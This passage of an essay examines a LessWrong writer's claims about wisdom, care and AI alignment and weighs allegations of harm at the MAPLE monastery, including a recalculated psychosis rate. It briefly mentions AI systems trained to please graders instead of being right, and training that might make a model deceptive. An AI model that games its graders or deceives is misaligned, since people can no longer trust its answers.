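Unreal didn't score this version, but replied to Pace's complaint about tone. Unreal had written that readers' failures suggested a blind spot or a refusal to look, and Pace had complained of being treated like "a particularly dense student". Unreal said they were trying to be blunt and literal. Pace answered that a direct request would be "Please can you close the door?" rather than a remark about the room being chilly, and that Unreal's talk of banana trees was closer to a riddle.

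Pace was right about this. Unreal had told him that a passing restatement would have to include their list of things that wisdom is not and the whole "discard" passage. Anyone could copy those out without understanding them, so the test would not show who understood. The tennis comparison is more useful because it includes a claim that could be wrong, that people are good underneath their conditioning. Unreal's only evidence for this is their own experience. A stroke can also feel natural and still send the ball into the net, but a tennis player has a coach and a scoreboard to show whether the new stroke is better.

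### An answer that takes no time

A reader asked why a worldview couldn't compute the best answer to any practical question to whatever precision a person needed. Unreal replied that they wanted the correct answer every time, not one that was "good enough", and that an answer even a fraction of a second late is too late. They concluded that the answer has to take no time, so "no compute is involved".

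Eli Tyre called this nonsensical or impossible. The fastest people take about 150 to 200 milliseconds to press a button when they see a signal. The signal takes 50 to 80 milliseconds to travel from the retina to the visual cortex, so the brain is behind events before it begins to process them. Nothing in a physical universe can respond instantly, because no signal travels faster than light. Tyre also argued that a response without computation can't depend on the situation. A rock with "don't worry, be happy" painted on it responds instantly, but it is right only if that message is the perfect response to everything. He asked whether he was missing the point.

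The rock is a better objection than the reaction times because it relies on Unreal's own standard, that people should stop holding fixed positions. If a person responds differently to a drowning child and a swimming child, something in them has to register the difference, and registering it is a computation, however quick. Without any computation, they would respond the same way every time, as a rock does, and that is a completely fixed position.

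Unreal said Tyre was "getting close" and argued that worldviews can never be fast enough, so the goal is to drop them all, including the idea of being fast enough. Unreal counted the physical universe as a worldview too, and said anyone who holds on to it is already stuck. Unreal wrote that neurons and reaction times can still operate as normal once all of that is gone, and added that talking was reaching the end of its usefulness. The next person to reply asked what was wrong with a 200-millisecond delay, and said that failing an apparently impossible test was no reason to change what one was doing.

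Unreal gives up the literal claim of "no compute" by allowing that the neurons carry on as normal. If an awakened person's brain takes 200 milliseconds to respond and does the usual processing, the answer takes time and computation. "No compute" can then only describe how acting feels, or how the person relates to it. But Unreal had used the phrase to explain why no amount of computing could produce right answers, and a description of how acting feels can't support that.

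On a weaker reading, training might shorten the pause people often take between seeing what to do and doing it. During that pause, they find reasons to do what is safer or more convenient. Someone who notices a colleague falsifying data may know at once that they should speak up, then spend the next week persuading themselves that it isn't their business. This reading is physically possible and fits Unreal's worry about minds that change their answers out of fear, though Unreal never puts it this way.

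The weaker reading works only where the person's first perception was right. Sometimes the week of thinking reveals that the data were fine, and acting at once would have ruined an innocent colleague. And for many questions, such as whether a new training method will make an AI system deceptive, there is no first perception to act on. So the weaker reading supports courage in situations that people already understand, but not the claim that they will reach the correct answer every time.

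### Whether dropping views is itself a view

plex was one of the more sympathetic critics. They agreed that every set of concepts is insufficient, and thought that people who keep dissolving their concepts grow faster, because they come back with more of what they have learned fitted together. Unreal rewrote this in a more extreme form. In Unreal's version, concepts are useful if and only if people use them to let go of all concepts, and coming back to build a better structure is a return to delusion. People have to use delusion to escape delusion, because it is all they have to work with.

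plex would have accepted "especially" in place of "if and only if". They also expected the process to settle down over time if it was going well, because there is a true pattern for it to settle on. Then they offered a gentle guess, that Unreal had become so committed to letting go that letting go was now a fixed view of its own.

Unreal answered that this commitment is safer than others because it will eventually dissolve itself, and so has an "expiration date". They added that no process is safe to hold on to, and that a person isn't a process anyway. The point about expiration is a fair reply in principle, since a climber can depend on a rope for the whole descent and still intend to leave it at the bottom. But it is a prediction about the future, and plex was asking about Unreal's present view. "If and only if" is about as firm as a view can be, and nothing in the exchange suggests that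 Unreal held it tentatively.

Another commenter raised a broader version of the worry, arguing that people tire of belief systems, so the most attractive system would deny being one. It would have a dogma that there is no dogma, rituals for people who believe they have none, and leaders who deny leading anyone. The commenter ended, "So, basically... science." Unreal was delighted and called science "the best cult because it convincingly denies being one at all".

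The commenter then explained that the sentence had originally ended with Buddhism, until they noticed that it applied to science too. Many people leave one system and think they are free, then find they have joined another, and even a rule of abandoning every system on sight is a system. The commenter allowed that some views are less wrong than others, but pointed out that not noticing one's priors is different from having none. They also said that when a person believes they are free of systems, this is very weak evidence for anyone else, since nearly everybody believes it about themselves.

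Unreal's years as a secular humanist support the commenter, because to Unreal they felt just like seeing clearly. To their credit, Unreal doesn't claim to be free of views yet, but they don't explain in the essay how they could tell real freedom from another comfortable system. MAPLE has teachers, a daily schedule and a doctrine, so the question should at least come up there.

### What an alignment researcher would do differently

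Taken literally, Unreal's account of wisdom gives a researcher nothing to build. If wisdom involves no process and no computation, no AI model can have it, because a model is entirely computation. That is hard to reconcile with Unreal's hope that people might teach the old answers to technology. Unreal also complains in the essay that AI systems are "Totally subject to reward-punishment mechanisms" and can't track truth. The problem is real, because training that rewards a model for pleasing its graders can teach it to please them instead of being right. But researchers found that problem by studying models, and they can work on it without a theory of awakening.

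The claim could make more difference to how researchers treat their own ideas. plex thought most people have far too little fluidity in their concepts, and a field as young as alignment probably contains some bad concepts. A researcher who has spent five years on one picture of how AI might go wrong has strong reasons not to notice that newer systems don't fit it. If meditation makes the mismatch easier to notice, that is a real benefit, and it doesn't require giving up models, since the researcher would drop the old picture and look for a better one.

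One reader of the essay said meditation had done something like this for them. They had left AI risk work after they began to doubt that its researchers could admit when a research agenda was failing, and they said the calm they gained from practice let them face thoughts they would once have pushed away. They had also come to feel that current kinds of AI were unlikely to threaten human survival, although they couldn't fully say why. Unreal had let go of many of the same ideas but still believed that AI could destroy all life. At least one of them is wrong about the danger, and a researcher would have to study what AI systems do to find out which.

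## Care, motives and whether training at MAPLE produces them

Unreal's account of care is more practical than their account of wisdom because it starts with something anyone can try. Unreal asks people to check their motive before speaking or acting, since they may be avoiding something unpleasant, craving something, or intending to deceive. Unreal also wants people to take responsibility for the effects of what they say, and to think about those effects even when what they say is accurate.

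### Motives and the effects of speech

Suppose a researcher discovers that an AI company's safety test missed a dangerous behaviour. They might tone down the report because they have friends at the company, or exaggerate the problem because they would enjoy the attention. Noticing either temptation would improve the report, and doesn't require enlightenment. But it wouldn't show whether the test is flawed, since even a jealous rival can be right about a flaw. Most critics also have several motives at once, so a researcher who waited for a pure one might never publish.

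The demand to own the effects of speech is harder to defend in full. One objection is that truthful critics will keep useful warnings to themselves if they have to bear every consequence of what they say. They already have reason to stay quiet, because much of the burden of a warning falls on them while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Many of the consequences also depend on what other people choose to do. If the company punishes an innocent employee after the report comes out, the company deserves most of the blame.

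A narrower duty to avoid carelessness and needless cruelty, and to correct mistakes, seems right. Unreal did something like this when Ben Pace complained of being talked down to. They hadn't read their comment that way, but they apologised for how it came across and kept to the argument.

Unreal holds rationalists to a high standard because they have taken on "global-scale responsibility". This is reasonable, since people who volunteer to steer a dangerous technology on everyone's behalf can't reasonably object when others examine their character. The same applies to MAPLE, which hopes to build or shape advanced AI. Unreal also argues that religious institutions have centuries-old systems that are fairly good at rooting out evil-doing among their own members. MAPLE is young, but if it has inherited anything like those systems, there should be evidence of them in how it handles complaints.

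### Saints who understand existential risk

The LessWrong user herschel lived at MAPLE from 2019 to 2021 and later worked for it remotely. Although he doubts that a monastery will help with AI, his *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* (2025) gives one of the clearest explanations of how it might, describing MAPLE's plan as he understands it.

He starts from the history of monasteries. People seem to have invented monasticism independently at least three times, and he thinks monasteries produce a small but fairly steady number of saints, whose virtue even foreigners can recognise. He also thinks the AI race will most likely end in human extinction. Nobody wants this, but the incentives push everyone towards it, and resisting them and building a way out for others may take very unusual virtue and skill. Existing monasteries are conservative and premodern, so MAPLE is trying to produce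 saints who can grasp existential risk.

A commenter under herschel's post doubted the argument from history, saying that oppressive institutions have also appeared independently many times, which shows only that they are good at surviving. The commenter thought people admire monks largely because their culture tells them to. That doesn't explain why people from other cultures admire some of the same monks. But herschel himself thinks MAPLE has produced too few even of what he calls "micro-saints".

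Such people might affect AI in three ways, according to herschel. They could use their wisdom to solve technical alignment, which he finds mostly silly. They could spread it through the technology industry and purify the culture from within, which he thinks is unlikely but more plausible. Or they could somehow resolve the incentives behind the AI race, within and between countries.

He doubts all of this partly because he thinks people at MAPLE, except probably one AI researcher, don't understand AI or the incentives behind it well enough to do anything useful in research or politics. He is also sceptical of attempts to change a culture, because the religious revivals of the last two centuries mostly produced a few decades of devotion among their own members. MAPLE likes to cite the Quakers' influence on the abolition of slavery, but he suspects that economic incentives mattered more. He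 sees no way for MAPLE to succeed in the time available.

herschel is still sympathetic to much of what MAPLE believes. He agrees that modern culture is confused and is forgetting what joy and love were for, which is close to Unreal's claim that most people are confused about what is good. But he doesn't think "direct apprehension of goodness" will solve alignment. His view is a useful check on Unreal's, because he accepts much of the diagnosis and has seen the treatment.

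Another commenter, who knew MAPLE only from reading about it, thought the plan had never made sense. They argued that people who greatly inspire others rarely start out in a school for becoming inspiring. They added that even if MAPLE did produce virtuous people who cared about existential risk, those people wouldn't be famous, powerful or especially skilled, so it was hard to see how they would change much. herschel replied that many religious leaders trained in established institutions, but to explain how such people might change much, he could offer only the three routes he already doubted.

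The second point is a serious problem for Unreal too. If confusion about goodness makes AI dangerous, it matters whose confusion it is. Even if training at MAPLE made someone a saint, that wouldn't make an AI company less confused if the person had no say in how the company trains its models.

The former AI fellow at MAPLE, who also commented under herschel's post, gave a more favourable account that partly answers this. The fellow thinks the graduates don't need power, because MAPLE is designing a trustworthy religion to offer to people who have it. The fellow calls these people "cyborgs" and expects them to build AI so closely into their work that they become far more capable than everyone else, but also lonelier and more confused. On this account, they will look for new ways of finding meaning when older ones fail them, and everyone's future will depend on how kind and wise they are.

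This is at least a mechanism, but it works only if AI improves gradually enough for a religion to spread and if powerful people want a religion that might require them to give something up. The fellow liked the idea because it was so unlike other approaches to alignment, but wanted tests that could prove its underlying claims false.

herschel's argument about harm is more troubling. He points out that special forces soldiers end up traumatised and that no reasonable person thinks this is always unacceptable. He argues that people should be more willing to accept modest harm to trainees when the stakes are high enough. He thinks MAPLE traumatises nearly all its members at least a little, but that most arrive already traumatised and probably leave in about the same condition or slightly better.

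A commenter called this "Pascal's abuser", meaning someone who does obvious harm and excuses it with a microscopic chance of saving the world. herschel conceded this might be a hole in his explanation. He suggested comparing MAPLE to a startup, which people join knowing they will probably burn out and might achieve something extraordinary. But he added that MAPLE doesn't tell people to expect moderate psychological damage. This omission undermines the comparison and is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that MAPLE is careful about informed consent.

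### The former resident's letter

The former resident who wrote the 2026 letter about MAPLE attended 26 retreats there. They call going to MAPLE the best decision they ever made and leaving the second best. They report seeing people there make lifelong friends, give up addictions, and become less anxious and more willing to take on responsibility.

They also allege that MAPLE controls its residents more than the four other monasteries they have visited do. By their account, residents sleep about six hours a night, and about five on retreat. Forall has told the community, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." He scores residents on their trustworthiness, partly by whether they trust him, and the scores affect who gets leadership positions and solitary retreats. A microphone now records residents' private interviews with him. MAPLE says the purpose is to send residents their recordings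 automatically. The former resident also alleges that Forall once asked a roomful of people what proportion of traumatised students would be acceptable.

Some of the allegations bear directly on Unreal's advice about motives. According to the former resident, people at MAPLE treated their distrust of Forall as a delusion and tried to dissolve it by following the breath. The resident says those who came to trust him again rarely did so because anyone had answered their concerns. The letter quotes Forall as saying that critics who had left "would rather destroy your practice than face their fear."

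If this is accurate, MAPLE has applied motive-checking to other people. People may learn something by asking whether fear is distorting their own judgment, but a teacher who decides which of his students' doubts come from fear can dismiss any complaint without finding out whether it is true. Students who have learned to let go of their views will also find it harder to hold on to a justified complaint.

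The former resident also says that official channels worked badly. In January 2022 Forall asked a resident with training as a therapist to interview former trainees. Eleven described powerful retreats and a close community, but also panic attacks, severe distress and leaders who treated feedback as psychological projection. The interviewer proposed moderate reforms such as exit interviews and an accountability board. According to the letter, Forall never replied to the interviewer, and months later told the community that the report "lacked clarity". In 2023 former members sent a report of about 50 pages to the board, which Forall chairs. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's former students replaced them.

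In the discussion below the letter, herschel wrote that its factual claims seemed broadly true as far as he knew. Others remember some events differently. The former resident says that Shinzen Young, a meditation teacher who helped found MAPLE, asked Forall to speak less about societal collapse and to stop giving trainees demanding, unpaid professional work. According to the letter, Forall responded by deriding Young in front of the whole community. Another person who was there remembers Forall welcoming the recommendations and says the community made some changes.

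The letter is organised around a model of control over behaviour, information, thought and emotion by Steven Hassan, a counsellor and former member of the Unification Church. herschel objected that using this model assumes the conclusion, because MAPLE's methods would be condemned under it even if they were appropriate. A commenter similarly pointed out that people often join the military because they want it to take control of their lives and change them. But another replied that even genuine cults act reasonably within their own view of the world, so a group's own view can't be the standard.

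Another commenter judged the alleged dynamics by a standard MAPLE should accept, arguing that they wouldn't plausibly lead to good AI safety research. This seems right, because researchers need to notice mistakes and point them out, and tired people who have learned to distrust their own doubts will do this badly.

The letter also alleges that Forall told residents that he had used deep meditation to read the collective mind of the world's AI systems, and that these systems were definitely suffering. A current resident objected that MAPLE's word for such a collective mind is a useful name for something real. The former resident agreed that people can discuss the idea without mysticism, but maintained that Forall's claim to have contacted this mind was mystical. If he did make the claim, it strengthens herschel's doubt that MAPLE understands AI well enough to help.

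### The estimate of psychosis cases

The former resident believes that five residents they know personally had some form of psychosis during training or afterwards. Two of these cases were severe enough for involuntary hospital treatment. The former resident calculates a rate of 14% from five cases over about five years and about 35 residents, compared with a lifetime rate of about 3% for American adults. They aren't certain about every case and expect others to disagree about some, but they think there were cases they never heard about.

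The 14% rate wrongly divides the five cases by 35, which elsewhere in the letter is the most people who lived at MAPLE at any one time. Residents came and went, so many more than 35 people were at risk of becoming ill over the five years. If MAPLE always had 35 residents and each stayed for two years, about 120 people would have lived there in that period, and the rate would be about 4%. If the average stay was one year, the total would be about 210 people and the rate 2.4%, which is below the lifetime rate.

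The comparison with a lifetime rate has the opposite fault, because people accumulate a 3% risk over decades and the letter's cases cover about five years. Spread evenly over fifty adult years, 3% comes to 0.06% a year. At that rate, the expected number of cases among 35 residents in five years is about 0.1. Even if the former resident had followed all 210 people for the full five years, it would be about 0.6. Many residents were in their twenties and thirties, when psychosis often begins, so the true expected number is probably higher, but it would have to be about eight times as high to reach five.

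So 14% is a poor estimate of a resident's risk, but five real cases would still be far more than expected. That wouldn't show that the training caused them, since MAPLE may attract people who are already vulnerable, as herschel's remark about trauma suggests. The count also depends on one person's judgment instead of medical records.

The possibility matters for Unreal's argument even if most of the cases involve vulnerable people, because Unreal suggests this kind of training to people who already feel sick about AI. Unreal also warns that someone who tries to drop their worldviews without a teacher could go mad, but the people in the letter had a teacher.

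### What insiders know

Goldenberg (2026), in *The Case for MAPLE*, defends the monastery after living there for more than five years, including a period as Head of Operations. Goldenberg argues that the mind is a root cause of existential risk, that rationality training isn't enough to correct it, and that the world needs a new monastery that can. This is close to Unreal's own argument. Goldenberg calls the harsh criticisms of MAPLE "spurious or confused" and says the reply to them rests on the case for the mission. But whether the training makes some people ill doesn't depend on whether the mind is a root cause of existential risk. Goldenberg has some claim to independence, since the essay was written shortly before a planned departure from MAPLE and Goldenberg expected it to make finding work harder.

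Outsiders can get things wrong as well. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026), a newsletter responding to Sam Kriss's New Yorker profile of the group, describes a founder who tells his followers to cut off all contact with the outside world. The former resident gives a milder account, even while arguing that MAPLE is a cult. In that account, residents' outside contact shrank a great deal, but they had 20 days off a year and some kept up friendships elsewhere.

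Zen students traditionally decide which teachers to trust by dharma transmission, in which a recognised teacher certifies that a student has understood. Zen Buddhists trace this chain of teachers back to the Buddha. A Zen practitioner commenting under herschel's post believed that Forall had some permission to teach but had not received transmission, which made it harder to trust him when things seemed to go wrong. Herschel replied that transmission hardly mattered and that teachers have to demonstrate their own reliability. Transmission is imperfect evidence, since in Japan it is sometimes used to pass a temple from father to son. But without it, people deciding whether to train at MAPLE have to rely more on what its members tell them.

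In an earlier dispute, Unreal claimed to have far more evidence about MAPLE than outsiders did. That was surely true, since Unreal had lived there. The reply was that insiders in past cases had given similar assurances and been wrong. An insider sees much more of daily life, but also stands to lose friends, a home and years of effort by concluding that something is wrong.

Good experiences can also mislead insiders, who may report them truthfully and still be wrong about whether a group is safe. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes Black Lotus, a group whose leader supposedly understood its framework best and so gained a lot of control over the members, which he used unwisely. One person interviewed still cherishes the peak experiences the group had when the leader wasn't there.

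The former resident once gave this kind of assurance. In January 2022, after more than a year and a half at MAPLE, they sent the board *What is MAPLE to me?*, which called MAPLE a "little enclave of Goodness" and offered to dedicate the next few years of their life to growing it. They also told newcomers that they could trust the place. They now regret both. Their later judgment could be biased too, since they have spent much of the time since leaving with former residents in distress, but the change shows that an insider's confidence is weak evidence about the place.

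Unreal was more candid during a controversy in late 2021. A former apprentice at Oak, MAPLE's California branch, publicly alleged that one of its leaders had sexually assaulted her and that the organisation had covered it up. Unreal conceded that MAPLE and Oak had made serious mistakes, and said that Oak had closed and its leaders no longer held power. Unreal also described a plan for an internal investigation to collect former trainees' experiences, with the assault allegation handled separately. The former apprentice replied that an organisation investigating itself had a conflict of interest, and asked for an independent investigator. A few weeks later Forall commissioned the interviews with former trainees that, according to the former resident, he later dismissed as lacking clarity.
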